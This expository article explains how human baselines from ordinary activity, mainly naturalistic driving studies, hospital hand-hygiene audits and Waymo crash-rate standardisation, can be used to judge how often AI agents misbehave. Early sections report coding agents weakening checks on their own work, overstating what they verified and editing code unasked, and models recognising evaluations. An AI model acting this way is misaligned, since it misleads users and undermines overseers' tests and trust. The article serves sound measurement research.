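# Human Behavioural Baselines from Naturalistic Data for Evaluating AI Agents

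## What is a human behavioural baseline, and why take it from ordinary activity?

A human behavioural baseline is a measured rate or distribution of human behaviour that researchers compare with a machine's behaviour. Any claim that a machine errs more or less often than a person would depends on such a baseline. Researchers who study self-driving cars can use human crash rates, but those who study AI agents mostly have no equivalent. An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that pursues a user's goal by taking actions such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. Many agents write software. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, where a session is one continuous stretch of work by an agent for one user. In a typical session, the person made most decisions about what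 to do, and the agent made most decisions about how to do it.

Some of those decisions are bad. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study from the AI research organisation Transluce, used a language model to judge records of coding agents working for real users. In 1.9% of the public sessions, it found a severe case of the agent weakening a check on its own work without permission, and in 1.8% it found a severe case of the agent overstating what it had done or verified. These rates are hard to interpret because programmers also skip code reviews and report that everything works without checking, and the study gives no figure for how often they do. The agents would be far worse than the people they assist if competent engineers did such things in one stretch of work out of a thousand, but better if the engineers did them in one out of twenty.

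### Events, exposure and rates

A comparison of this sort starts with an event, an outcome that researchers define in writing and count. The definition has to be narrow. *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?* (2026) gave agents a task folder and distinguished two kinds of unrequested behaviour. Opening a file in the folder that the assignment did not require counted as curiosity, while going outside the folder or attempting a restricted action counted as probing. The rules referred only to recorded actions, not to intent. A second language model, rating every task independently, agreed with the rule-based scoring of probing on 98.4% of tasks, and a human reviewer agreed on all 50 tasks in a random sample. A rule about recorded actions can also be applied to a person's log, which makes it useful for measuring a human baseline.

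Exposure is the amount of activity in which the event could have happened, such as miles driven, sessions or actions taken. A rate is the number of events divided by exposure, and the rate ratio is the machine's rate divided by the human rate. Epidemiologists also use "exposure" to mean a suspected cause of an outcome, and *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?* uses it that way.

Suppose an agent carries out 20,000 tasks and deletes a file without authorisation in 60 of them, while human engineers carry out 10,000 tasks of the same kind and do so in 10. The raw counts make the agent look six times as bad. The rates are 3 per 1,000 tasks and 1 per 1,000, so:

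rate ratio = (60 ÷ 20,000) ÷ (10 ÷ 10,000) = 3

A ratio of 1 would mean that the agent deletes files without authorisation as often as the engineers do, and a ratio below 1 would mean that it does so less often.

The arithmetic is simple, but the numbers are hard to get, especially in open-ended deployment, where users set their own tasks in their own working environments and there is no answer key. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a study of 20,574 real sessions, describes agents that took a question meant for discussion as permission to change the code. The same edit would have been proper if the developer had asked for it. Whether something counts as an event therefore often depends on what the user wanted, which a researcher has to infer from the record.

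### Two kinds of human baseline

Most human baselines in AI research come from tests. Researchers give people the same questions or tasks that the model received and compare the scores. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, has published guidance for outside evaluators called *Best Practice*. The guidance says that a human baseline can show whether a score of 10% is strong or poor, provided that the baseline is statistically robust. It does not cover propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a system is to behave in a certain way.

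Test baselines are often inadequate even for their intended purpose, comparing people with models. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, drew on measurement theory and AI evaluation research to build a framework for designing, running and reporting human baselines, then used a checklist based on it to review 115 baselines from evaluations of large AI models. They found that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure differences between people and models robustly. Developers and researchers nevertheless often describe models as superhuman based on such comparisons. Weak design makes the resulting numbers misleading, and readers can't check for this when the documentation is poor.

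Wei and colleagues' checklist is meant for planning and reporting new baselines as well as judging old ones. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a separate standard for reports on models' chemical and biological capabilities, shows the kind of detail a reader needs. Evaluators who follow it state how many people took part, what qualifications they had and how the evaluators recruited them. They also describe the test conditions, including the resources participants could use, and any differences between the human and model tests. Evaluators without a human baseline explain why one would have been inappropriate or infeasible.

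Even a baseline that met all of these demands would show only what people can do when assessed. Any competent programmer can run the tests before reporting that they pass, so the question about the coding agents depends on how often programmers do this in their ordinary work. Answering it requires the other kind of human baseline, a rate taken from records of ordinary activity.

A few such rates already exist. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compares pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code, from people and from five coding agents. Signs of a hardcoded credential, a password or key written directly into the program, appeared in 2.2% of the human pull requests. The rate was 3.3% for Claude Code, 1.5 times the human rate, and 0.5% for both Codex and Cursor, about 0.2 times the human rate. The human rate comes from ordinary work rather than a test of whether people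 keep passwords out of code. Because no one controlled the assignments, part of the difference may come from the kind of change each group was making. A test baseline would hold the task fixed but lose the ordinary conditions.

Psychologists who study work call the two sides of this distinction maximum performance, which is what people can do, and typical performance, which is what they will do. In the model that Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli proposed in 1988, three conditions bring out maximum performance: people know that someone is evaluating them, they have accepted an instruction to do their best, and the task is short enough for them to stay focused. In typical performance, people are relatively unaware of any evaluation, no one has told them to try their hardest, and the observation lasts a long time. Most real situations fall between the two.

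*Working Hard and Working Smart* (Klehe and Anderson, 2007) tested the model experimentally. For an hour and a half, 138 students looked up product prices on the websites of two hardware retailers, a task chosen because it was easy to learn and tiresome to keep up. Under maximum-performance conditions, the students' motivation rose. Their knowledge and skill then correlated more closely with their performance, and their effort mattered less. A short, supervised test thus removes much of the variation in effort, and with it a good part of what a baseline of conduct is supposed to capture. Lapses such as skipping a check are presumably among the first to disappear.

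Driving shows the same gap between skill and conduct, with higher stakes. In *Association between driver training, involvement in four-wheeled motor sport, and crashes*, Heesch and Ng (2017) reviewed research on whether better-trained drivers crash less. They found limited evidence that technical skill alone lowers crash risk. Courses that teach technical skills to licensed drivers did not improve road safety and may have harmed it. Practice and the wish to drive safely seemed to matter more. Heesch and Ng acknowledge that many of the studies were weak, so their review gives reason to avoid inferring conduct from skill but does not reliably measure the gap between them.

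### How test conditions change conduct

Hospitals provide some of the clearest evidence that people behave differently when watched, because infection-control teams have long observed whether staff clean their hands. *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2018) compared open with secret observation at a hospital in Taiwan. The Hawthorne effect is a change in behaviour caused by being studied. Known observers, mostly nurses, recorded some of the occasions on which staff should have cleaned their hands, and medical students and other trainees secretly recorded others. The researchers matched 3,047 pairs of occasions by occupation, department, time and place. Staff complied on 78% of the openly observed occasions and 55% of the secretly observed ones.

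A machine that complied 65% of the time would do worse than the staff did under open observation but better than they did under secret observation.

Subtracting a fixed amount would not correct the figures from open observation, because the gap between open and secret observation varied. It was 30 percentage points for nurses and 11 for physicians, and it ranged from 11 points in intensive care to 41 in outpatient clinics. Nurses complied more often than physicians under open observation (84% versus 68%) but slightly less often under secret observation (54% versus 57%). The open and secret observers were different sorts of people, which may explain some of this, although they had nearly the same training and passed the same certification.

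More recently, Rahe, Exner and Kruse (2026), in *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations*, tracked the effect over time in a German intensive care unit, using dispensers that logged every use. The staff already knew what to do, but they used the dispensers more when an observer arrived and returned to their earlier level as soon as the session ended.

Other settings may not show a gap of this size. *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect* (McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne, 2014) covered 19 studies designed to detect the effect, all but one from the health sciences. Twelve found some statistically significant evidence of it. The review concluded that taking part in research can change behaviour, but that little is certain about how much, when or why. The method of observation also seems to matter. *Evaluating the impact of video cameras on participant behaviour in research* (Herath,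 Kulas and colleagues, 2026) pooled nine studies in which people reported whether a camera had altered their behaviour, and about 15% said that it had. According to the paper, cameras probably disturb people less than a human observer does, and several of the studies it reviewed suggest that the disturbance fades with time. However, the results varied widely between studies, and people may not notice how a camera affects them.

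A related problem is that language models can partly distinguish evaluations from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models transcripts of both kinds and asked which were which. The score was equivalent to the chance that a model rates a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random transcript of real use, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each family of closed models the newest did best. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of six models, and in every one it could separate test prompts from deployment prompts with some success.

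A model that can recognise a test does not necessarily act on that recognition, and Li and colleagues did not measure whether their models did. They do cite experiments in which researchers altered the internal signals associated with this awareness and saw safety-relevant behaviour change. They also point out that a model might behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it has detected a simulation in which nothing real is at stake. This makes it hard to tell which way a test result is biased, whereas the hospital observers knew the likely direction of their error.

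Realistic material reduces the problem. Before releasing a new model, researchers at OpenAI replayed past conversations through it to forecast how often it would misbehave in use. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* reports that, for kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. A comparison method built from deliberately difficult prompts was right 54% of the time, little better than chance. According to OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation*, models do not seem able to tell the replayed conversations from real ones.

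A baseline should come from observed behaviour because self-reports can be inaccurate. Heesch and Ng note that drivers who report their own crashes tend to leave out the minor ones, and models' descriptions of their own behaviour are no more reliable. *AgentHabit* (2026) asked 14 models how they usually behave and compared their answers with what they did on everyday tasks. In every answer, the model said it would point out conflicts between a user's requirements and offer an alternative, but the models did this 43% of the time.

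### Why driving is the best-developed case

A fair comparison of conduct therefore needs records of both the person and the machine in ordinary use. Researchers have taken such comparisons furthest in driving, which has several advantages that office work lacks. Crashes are conspicuous and leave official records. Heesch and Ng, for example, count an unplanned event involving a vehicle on a road as a crash if it results in death, injury or a towed vehicle and is reported to the police. Distance is a natural unit of exposure for both human drivers and automated cars. An automated car also does much the same job as a human driver, on the same public roads and in the same traffic, whereas an AI agent may complete a programmer's task in a way that no programmer would.

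Road-safety researchers have also made mistakes that anyone comparing agents with office workers could repeat. In studies of driver training, Heesch and Ng found comparison groups drawn from different populations, samples too small for an event as rare as a crash, and reliance on drivers' own accounts. Most studies of motor sport ignored how far or how long people drove.

Three tools from this field are relevant to evaluating agents. Naturalistic studies record people in their ordinary activity, without set tasks or an experimenter present. Dividing event counts by exposure gives rates that researchers can compare. Surrogate safety measures use frequent events, such as near-misses, to estimate the risk of harms too rare to count directly.

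## How do researchers record what people do when no one is testing them?

Road-safety researchers put cameras and sensors in volunteers' cars and record their driving for a year or more. The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute first did this on a large scale for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. Dingus, Klauer and colleagues (2006), in *The 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study*, report that 78 of the 100 vehicles belonged to private owners. Over 12 to 13 months per vehicle, the study recorded about 2 million miles and almost 43,000 hours of driving by 241 people. All of it came from one region, northern Virginia and metropolitan Washington, according to Virginia Tech (2005).

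Two million miles of driving include few crashes, so researchers using datasets of that size had to pool crashes with near-crashes to estimate risk. The naturalistic driving study of the Second Strategic Highway Research Program (SHRP 2) was large enough that researchers could study many questions without pooling the two. Between 2010 and 2013 it followed about 3,400 drivers at six sites, the largest in Seattle, Tampa and Buffalo. The Transportation Research Board's *What is the SHRP 2 Safety Data?* reports that the study recorded about 35 million miles of driving and more than a million hours of video.

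### From the ignition to the database

Hankey, Perez and McClafferty (2016), in *Description of the SHRP 2 Naturalistic Database*, describe how the institute turned these recordings into countable events. Each car carried four cameras, facing the driver's face and hands, the road ahead and the road behind. Other instruments logged speed, braking, acceleration and the distance to objects in front. Recording began about 30 seconds after the driver switched on the ignition and stopped when the engine went off, so nobody had to decide which trips to keep.

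Staff first had to identify who was driving, because only people who had signed a consent form could be in the study and participants lent their cars to spouses, children and friends. They checked the video for nearly 99% of some 6.5 million trip files. They kept 5.5 million and dropped about 10.6% because the driver was unknown and had probably not consented. All but nine of the 3,358 vehicles had at least one such trip.

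A million hours of video was too much for anyone to watch, so the researchers looked for crashes by running a dozen search rules, called triggers, over the sensor data. One flagged any moment when a car braked at 0.65 g or harder, where 1 g is the acceleration due to gravity. Others looked for hard cornering, swerves or the activation of anti-lock brakes. The team set the thresholds low to miss few crashes, which produced many false alarms. Of the moments flagged for hard braking, 22% turned out to be a crash, a near-crash or a milder conflict, compared with 4% of those flagged for anti-lock brakes. Drivers could also press a button to report an incident, and 15% of those reports were valid.

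Reviewers then watched the video around each flagged moment, starting with the most violent signals, and in the end looked at parts of about 6.7% of the trips. They confirmed 1,549 crashes and 2,705 near-crashes. A crash was any contact that measurably transferred energy, or any unintended departure from the road. A near-crash was a situation in which someone had to brake, steer or accelerate rapidly to avoid one. Crashes fell into four levels of severity:

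- Level 1 crashes involved an airbag, an injury that warranted a doctor's visit, a rollover, towing or a very sharp change in speed.
- Level 2 crashes did at least about $1,500 of damage, as estimated from the video, or reached a comparable force.
- Level 3 crashes involved contact or a road departure with little or no damage.
- Level 4 crashes were low-risk tyre strikes, such as clipping a kerb in a tight turn.

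These definitions are specific to SHRP 2. The 100-Car study counted hitting a kerb as a crash if the car was travelling at more than 35 mph, according to an NHTSA report on the study's drivers. Researchers must reclassify the events before comparing crash rates from the two studies.

The counts are also minimums. Hankey and colleagues expected that many events, especially near-crashes, remained undetected in the recordings, because a car that narrowly misses the side of another may leave no trace in either car's sensor data. A later paper, *Second strategic highway research program naturalistic driving study methods*, gives more than 1,900 crashes and 6,900 near-crashes for the same study. The near-crash count had more than doubled, and so would any rate per mile based on it. The measured rate therefore depends partly on how much money was spent searching the video.

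Trained reviewers filled in 75 variables for each crash and near-crash, including what the driver was doing from five seconds before the event that triggered the conflict, such as the car in front braking, until the conflict ended. A second person checked each review. In periodic tests, the trained reviewers matched an expert answer key on 88% of items on average. Agreement was lower, between 70% and 80%, on the main variable describing what the driver had done wrong. Judging whether someone drove aggressively is more subjective than seeing whether an airbag went off, and a baseline of misconduct would consist largely of such judgements.

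### Sampling the driving in which nothing happened

Crashes alone cannot show what made them likely. Hankey and colleagues point out that drivers check their mirrors shortly before many crashes, but only because they check them all the time. To learn how common a behaviour is in ordinary driving, the researchers randomly selected 20,000 short stretches of uneventful driving. Every driver contributed at least one stretch, and those who had spent more time driving above 5 mph contributed proportionally more. Reviewers coded these stretches, which driving researchers call baselines, on 37 of the same variables.

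With crashes and uneventful stretches coded alike, a researcher can calculate an odds ratio: the odds that a behaviour was present before a crash, divided by the odds that it was present in ordinary driving. Because crashes are rare, the result approximates how many times the behaviour multiplies the risk. Dingus, Guo and Hankey (2016), in *Driver crash risk factors and prevalence evaluation using naturalistic driving data*, did this for 905 crashes. The counts appear in a re-analysis by Young, in *Adjusted Crash Odds Ratio Estimates of Driver Behavior Errors*. Drivers were doing something other than driving, such as using a phone, before 618 of the 905 crashes and in 10,247 of 19,732 uneventful stretches. That leaves 287 crashes and 9,485 stretches without a distraction:

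odds ratio = (618 ÷ 287) ÷ (10,247 ÷ 9,485) ≈ 2.0

Distraction, in other words, went with about twice the odds of a crash.

For a human baseline, the denominator is more useful than the ratio because it measures typical conduct, when nothing went wrong and no one had a reason to write a report. Ordinary drivers were distracted in 52% of the six-second windows that reviewers examined. They were making a driving error, such as speeding, in 9% of the uneventful 20-second windows. A comparable figure for programmers would be the share of randomly chosen working sessions in which they skipped a check.

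The odds ratio depends on the comparison group. The 2016 analysis used as its reference "model driving", stretches in which the driver was alert, attentive and sober, according to the Virginia Tech article *Researchers determine driver risks using large-scale, crash-only naturalistic database* (2016). Dingus acknowledges in *Naturalistic Driving Studies Fatigue Results* that this makes the odds ratios higher. Young disputes how consistently the analysis applied this standard. The analysis reported an odds ratio of 12.8 for speeding (95% confidence interval 10.1 to 16.2). Young found that this figure apparently combined drivers over the limit with drivers under the limit but too fast for the conditions, and that the analysis had not removed distracted or impaired drivers. After separating the two behaviours and removing those drivers from both groups, Young got 5.4 for exceeding the limit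 and 71.5 for driving too fast for the conditions. Both estimates have wide confidence intervals, and Young notes that matching crashes to similar road and traffic conditions might change them.

Matching has also changed estimates of the risk of phone use. *Large naturalistic study provides new window on driver distraction*, an analysis of SHRP 2 by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), found that drivers had about five times the odds of crashing while handling a phone, without adjustment for the driver or the surroundings. In *Crash Risk of Cell Phone Use While Driving*, Owens, Dingus and colleagues compared each crash with periods when the same person drove under similar conditions. Their estimates for phone use were somewhat lower than those of earlier studies, probably because phone use is more common among drivers and in situations that are already riskier. The SHRP 2 team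 considered but rejected a matched sample for the main database, because a sample chosen to resemble the crashes cannot show how common a behaviour is in driving generally.

### Google's cars and the SHRP 2 drivers

The first prominent study to use SHRP 2 as a baseline for a machine, rather than to compare people with each other, came out in January 2016. Google commissioned it from the same institute. In *Automated Vehicle Crash Rate Comparison Using Naturalistic Data*, Blanco, Atwood and colleagues used the SHRP 2 definitions to classify the crashes that Google's self-driving cars had in automated mode. They left out level 4 crashes, reasoning that most drivers would not regard such a bump as a crash. Their slides, *Safety on City Streets*, give the counts for 34.0 million miles of human driving and about 1.3 million miles of automated driving. The rates and ratios below are calculated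 directly from these figures, without adjusting for the drivers' ages.

| Severity | SHRP 2 crashes | Known to be police-reported | Google crashes | SHRP 2 rate per million miles | Google rate per million miles | Rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 120 | 34 | 2 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0.44 |
| Level 2 | 179 | 12 | 2 | 5.3 | 1.5 | 0.29 |
| Level 3 | 633 | 0 | 7 | 18.6 | 5.4 | 0.29 |
| Levels 1–3 | 932 | 46 | 11 | 27.4 | 8.5 | 0.31 |

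By this count, the cars crashed about a third as often as people did. If the researchers had known only about the human crashes known to have reached the police, they would have counted 46, or 1.35 per million miles. The same 11 Google crashes would then have put the cars' crash rate at 6.3 times the human rate. The human baseline differs by a factor of 20 between the two counts, although the drivers, miles and cars are the same.

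Much of the gap comes from minor crashes at level 3, such as scraped bumpers, which most people would not expect to reach the police. But counting only levels 1 and 2, which the researchers judged serious enough to report, still leaves 299 crashes against 46, a factor of 6.5. The true factor is probably somewhat smaller, since Hankey and colleagues say that no one knows how many of the crashes were reported.

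This error occurred with Google's self-driving cars. California required Google to report every crash, even minor ones, while the national figures included only crashes reported to the police. The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute (2016) put the rates at 8.7 crashes per million miles for Google's cars and 1.9 nationally, which made the cars look more than four times as dangerous. After the institute excluded minor crashes from Google's figure and adjusted the national figure for unreported crashes, Google's cars had the lower rate, at 3.2 compared with 4.2.

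The human crash counts are not entirely settled either. Hankey and colleagues, writing three months after the Google study, list 112 crashes at level 1 and 159 at level 2, while Blanco and colleagues list 120 and 179. Both list 633 at level 3. The counts probably differ because the database was still being revised. Using the smaller counts would lower the human rate for levels 1 and 2 together from 8.8 to 8.0 crashes per million miles, which would not change the comparison much.

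The small number of Google crashes is a bigger problem. Blanco and colleagues calculated exact Poisson confidence intervals for the cars, which show the range of underlying rates compatible with a small count. With two crashes in 1.3 million miles, the 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 5.6 per million miles. The human rates of 3.5 at level 1 and 5.3 at level 2 both fall inside it, so the cars could have been as prone to serious crashes as people were. With seven crashes at level 3, the interval is about 2.2 to 11.1, well below the human rate of 18.6. The institute likewise found that the cars had a significantly lower rate of minor crashes, but there was too much uncertainty to say the same of severe ones with confidence.

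The reviewers judged that the automated car was not at fault in any of the 11 crashes. The event count includes them anyway, just as it includes crashes in which human drivers were hit by others. A later paper, *Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates*, used naturalistic data to examine rear-end strikes separately, because they made up 73% of the automated car's crashes in autonomous mode in California. Counting only one type of crash helps to separate the car's behaviour from that of other drivers, but it leaves even fewer events to count.

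### Observers in the cockpit

Driving is a private activity that most adults do, so a closer precedent for skilled professional work is the Line Operations Safety Audit, in which trained observers sit in the cockpit on normal airline flights and record what the crew does. According to a working paper of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), researchers at the University of Texas developed the audit with funding from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. Airlines have used it since the late 1990s.

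Observers use a model called threat and error management. Threats are difficulties from outside the crew, such as bad weather or a late change of runway, and errors are the crew's own departures from procedure or intention. Observers record both, and how the crew dealt with them. They therefore record even an error that the captain catches ten seconds later, which would never appear in an accident report. Because the number of observed flights is known, researchers can also calculate how often crews err on flights that end without incident.

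*Line Operation Safety Audits (LOSA)* (Klinect, Murray and colleagues, 2003) defines the method by ten operating characteristics, and the FAA tells airlines in an advisory circular to follow all ten. The circular also covers how to train observers to a common standard and includes a sample observation form. Participation is voluntary, the observers are peers, and the airline promises not to punish anyone for what the observers see. Without that promise, a pilot would have good reason to refuse, or to follow procedures more strictly than usual while being observed. According to the FAA's guidance, the approach has since spread to maintenance, dispatch, air traffic control and customer service, so it does not depend on anything specific to flying.

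The promise removes pilots' fear of discipline, but they still want to look competent in front of a colleague, and they know the observer is sitting behind them. Error rates from these audits are therefore probably too low, just as hand-cleaning rates in the Taiwanese hospital were too high when staff knew they were being watched.

### Who agrees to be recorded, and at what price

Cameras seem to disturb people less. The 100-Car recordings include severe drowsiness, aggressive driving and traffic violations, and SHRP 2 drivers were distracted about half the time. People trying to impress a researcher would not drive this way. Some SHRP 2 drivers did not tell the researchers about a crash, although the study required it and they had agreed to be filmed. In a press article carried by Virginia Tech, Blanco attributed this to people not wanting others to think badly of them. The recordings show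 that people still drove badly on camera, but not how much worse they would have driven without cameras, since no one recorded those trips.

Volunteers may also differ from other people. Someone who drives drunk every weekend, for example, has a reason to refuse a camera. If participants were more careful than average, or became so, the human baseline crash rate is too low and a machine looks worse by comparison than it should. The age mix of a sample can have the opposite effect. The SHRP 2 sample did not match the age distribution of the country's drivers, so Blanco and colleagues adjusted its crash rates for age. They could do this because the study had recorded every participant's age. Researchers cannot make the same adjustment for willingness to be watched, because no one records it.

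Recording on this scale is expensive. Virginia Tech's institute alone received more than $50 million for SHRP 2, or over $50,000 for each crash at levels 1 to 3. Part of the money paid for more than 100 people to review the video, new ones for at most four hours a day, with a ten-minute break every hour to prevent mistakes from fatigue. Even so, the video did not always show what researchers needed. *Prevalence of Drowsy-Driving Crashes* (AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 2018) measured drowsiness from eyelid closure and had to discard 204 of 905 crashes, mostly because glare, sunglasses or poor video hid the driver's eyes.

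The footage that makes this method valuable is also intrusive, because it shows faces, homes and habits, and may show a driver committing an offence. SHRP 2's reviewers signed non-disclosure agreements and worked on computers without internet access, in rooms where phones were not allowed. The public website holds no identifying information, and only qualified researchers can obtain certain data (SHRP2, 2014). The ethics boards allowed the study to keep identifying data for up to 30 years after the last participant left, so that a later generation of researchers could use the recordings to study new questions.

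Safe-driving apps that insurers offer their customers now give researchers a cheaper source of data. In April 2026, IIHS's *Distracted driving* reported, based on such data, that drivers are more likely to use their phones while speeding. These apps can follow far more people than a study that must install equipment in each car, but they don't record the road or the driver's face, and their users know that an insurer is collecting the data.

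## What should the events be divided by?

Crash counts rise as a fleet drives more, even if it drives no worse. Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) reported 0.41 injury crashes per million miles over the cars' first 7.1 million driverless miles, or about three crashes. By June 2026 there had been 183, some 60 times as many, but the cars had also driven 38 times as far, so their rate had risen only to 0.67. That rise may be due to chance, since the early rate is based on only about three crashes, or to a change in counting. In October 2024, Waymo began to include injuries of unknown severity, according to its release notes (Waymo, 2025).

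### Miles, hours, trips and encounters

Researchers usually divide crashes by miles, because road agencies publish mileage for whole counties and Waymo publishes it for its fleet. A rate per mile measures the risk of driving a given distance. Dividing by a different unit measures something else and can reverse a ranking.

Hours measure time at risk. If two cars each crash once every 100,000 miles, but one averages 15 mph and the other 60 mph, the faster car crashes four times as often per hour. A rate per trip is closer to what a passenger wants to know, which is the risk of the ride home. It also includes the risk from the empty miles a robotaxi drives to reach its next customer, whereas a rate per mile adds those miles to the denominator.

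Encounters are occasions when a driver has to deal with another road user, so a rate per encounter comes closest to measuring skill. In 2017 the head of Cruise, another developer of self-driving cars, said that its cars had 39 times as many interactions in San Francisco as in suburban Phoenix. By Waymo's figures, people in San Francisco have 3.4 times as many injury crashes per mile as people in Phoenix. If the 39-fold ratio holds per mile and for human drivers too, San Francisco drivers have less than a tenth as many injury crashes per interaction as Phoenix drivers, despite having more per mile. But the 39-fold ratio is Cruise's own figure, and road agencies publish mileage rather than encounters. The same choice arises in evaluating AI agents, since a long session contains many more actions than a short one.

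The events have to match the denominator too, so a human crash rate per mile driven should count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A self-driving car that crashes once in 100 miles, with a car from outside its fleet, has done as well as each of them, but it looks twice as bad when compared with one crash per 200 miles. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

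Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis*, found this mistake in five published studies, including the one that Google commissioned from Virginia Tech. That study's national rate of 4.2 crashes per million miles, adjusted for unreported crashes, would be about 7.5 crashed vehicles per million miles if the 2022 ratio applied. The study's comparison with SHRP 2 drivers should not have this problem, because SHRP 2 recorded each instrumented car's crashes.

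### What people would have done on the machine's miles

A single human rate is a poor comparison when people and machines drive in different places. The usual remedy is to divide the driving into strata, such as cities or types of road, and to ask how many crashes people would have had if they had driven the machine's miles in each one:

expected events = sum over strata of (machine exposure × human rate)

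standardised rate ratio = observed events ÷ expected events

Epidemiologists call this indirect standardisation. Waymo publishes the data needed for the calculation on its Safety Impact hub, a web page that compares its driverless cars with human drivers. The table uses data through June 2026 for crashes in which anyone was hurt, regardless of fault. Multiplying the published miles by the published rates per million miles gives the expected and observed counts.

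| City | Cars' miles (millions) | Human rate | Expected crashes | Cars' rate | Observed crashes | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 1.95 | 180 | 0.56 | 52 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 6.71 | 553 | 0.67 | 55 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 2.49 | 167 | 0.86 | 58 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 3.25 | 68 | 0.52 | 11 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 6.44 | 56 | 0.81 | 7 | 87% |
| All five | 271.3 | 3.77 | 1,024 | 0.67 | 183 | 82% |

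The standardised rate ratio is 183 ÷ 1,024, or 0.18. It depends heavily on the human rates. If people everywhere crashed at the Los Angeles rate, the expected number would be 271.3 × 2.49, or about 676, and the cars' same 183 crashes would be a 73% reduction instead of 82%. The reduction would be 65% with Phoenix's rate and 90% with San Francisco's.

San Francisco accounts for 30% of the miles but 54% of the expected crashes, so the expected total depends more on its human crash rate than on any other city's. The crash rates of Waymo's cars vary much less between cities than the human rates do, and they are highest in Los Angeles, where the human rate is the second lowest. If each city's rates stayed the same, Waymo could report a larger overall reduction just by moving cars from Los Angeles to San Francisco.

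Direct standardisation instead applies the machine's rate in each stratum to the human mix of driving, to estimate what would happen if the machine took over people's journeys. This requires a reliable machine rate in every stratum, which is hard to estimate when there are only seven crashes, as in Atlanta.

Neither method shows whether robotaxis make the roads safer overall, because that also depends on how much they add to traffic. At a ratio of 0.18, injury crashes would increase only if robotaxis drove more than about 5.6 miles for each human mile they replaced. Miles that replace no human driving would add injury crashes. Waymo argues that overall mileage would have to rise by more than 80%, but this doesn't follow from the rates.

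### Human rates for the same streets

Scanlon and colleagues, all Waymo employees, built the human crash rates from public records for 2022. They took crashes from police reports and mileage from state road agencies, for the counties around Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. Because Waymo's service at that time used passenger cars and stayed off freeways, they removed heavy vehicles, motorcycles, highways and interstates from both the crashes and the miles. The state mileage did not distinguish types of vehicle, so they estimated the share driven by passenger vehicles from federal tables.

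The crash count and the mileage had to cover the same roads. Passenger vehicles in San Francisco County drove 862 million miles on surface streets, and 5,049 were in police-reported crashes on those streets, which gives 5.86 crashed vehicles per million miles. Dividing the same count by passenger-vehicle miles on all roads would have given 2.6, less than half that rate.

Location made the largest difference. The injury rate was 5.82 per million miles in San Francisco County and 1.76 nationally, so a national benchmark would have made human drivers in San Francisco look more than three times as safe as they were. Excluding freeways also raised the human rate for all police-reported crashes, by 19% nationally and 33% in San Francisco.

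A county still contains both crowded and quiet districts. Suppose that people have 8 crashes per million miles in a city's centre and 2 elsewhere, and do a quarter of their driving in the centre. Their overall rate is 3.5. Suppose also that a robotaxi fleet does three-quarters of its driving in the centre and has 4 crashes per million miles. People with the same mix of driving would have 6.5, so the fleet's rate is 38% lower than theirs, even though it is higher than people's overall rate.

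Since October 2024 Waymo has corrected for this with a method from Chen and colleagues, which divides the map into cells and weights the human crash rate in each cell by the miles that Waymo's cars drive there. This is again indirect standardisation, with much smaller strata. The current human rates are higher than the county figures of Scanlon and colleagues by 8% in Phoenix, 10% in Los Angeles and 15% in San Francisco, probably largely because of the reweighting. A higher human rate benefits Waymo, but the company publishes the human crashes, human miles and its own miles for each cell, so outsiders can repeat the calculation.

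The method cannot adjust for the time of day, because human mileage is available only as an annual average. Crash rates are higher late at night, and Scanlon and colleagues note that ride-hailing fleets may do more of their driving then. If Waymo's fleet does, the human rate is too low and makes the cars look worse than they should. Weather may favour the cars instead, because the human records cover whatever weather people drove in. Kusano and colleagues report that Waymo's operating domain in 2023 excluded thick fog, heavy rain and blowing sand. A system's operating domain is the set of places, conditions and tasks in which it is used, and to which a claim about it applies.

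### Two human rates for San Francisco

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, a study supported by IIHS, used a human injury rate of 1.27 per million miles for San Francisco. That is less than a fifth of Waymo's 6.71. The published figures make it possible to trace most of the gap:

| Injury rate per million miles | Area | Vehicles | Corrected for unreported crashes | Period |
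|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.27 | Urbanized area, including Oakland | All | No | 2022–2024 |
| 1.39 | Urbanized area, including Oakland | All | No | 2022 |
| 3.98 | San Francisco County | Passenger | No | 2022 |
| 5.82 | San Francisco County | Passenger | Yes | 2022 |
| 6.71 | Where Waymo's cars drive | Passenger | Yes | 2022, at least until September 2025 |

Most of the gap comes from the change of area, which nearly triples the rate. In 2022 people drove 8.2 billion miles on non-freeway roads in the urbanized area. Passenger vehicles on surface streets in San Francisco County drove about a tenth of that distance, but the county had about three-tenths of the area's vehicles in injury crashes. These shares are approximate because the two studies classified roads and vehicles separately. The type of vehicle matters little, since passenger vehicles account for over 90% of urban driving.

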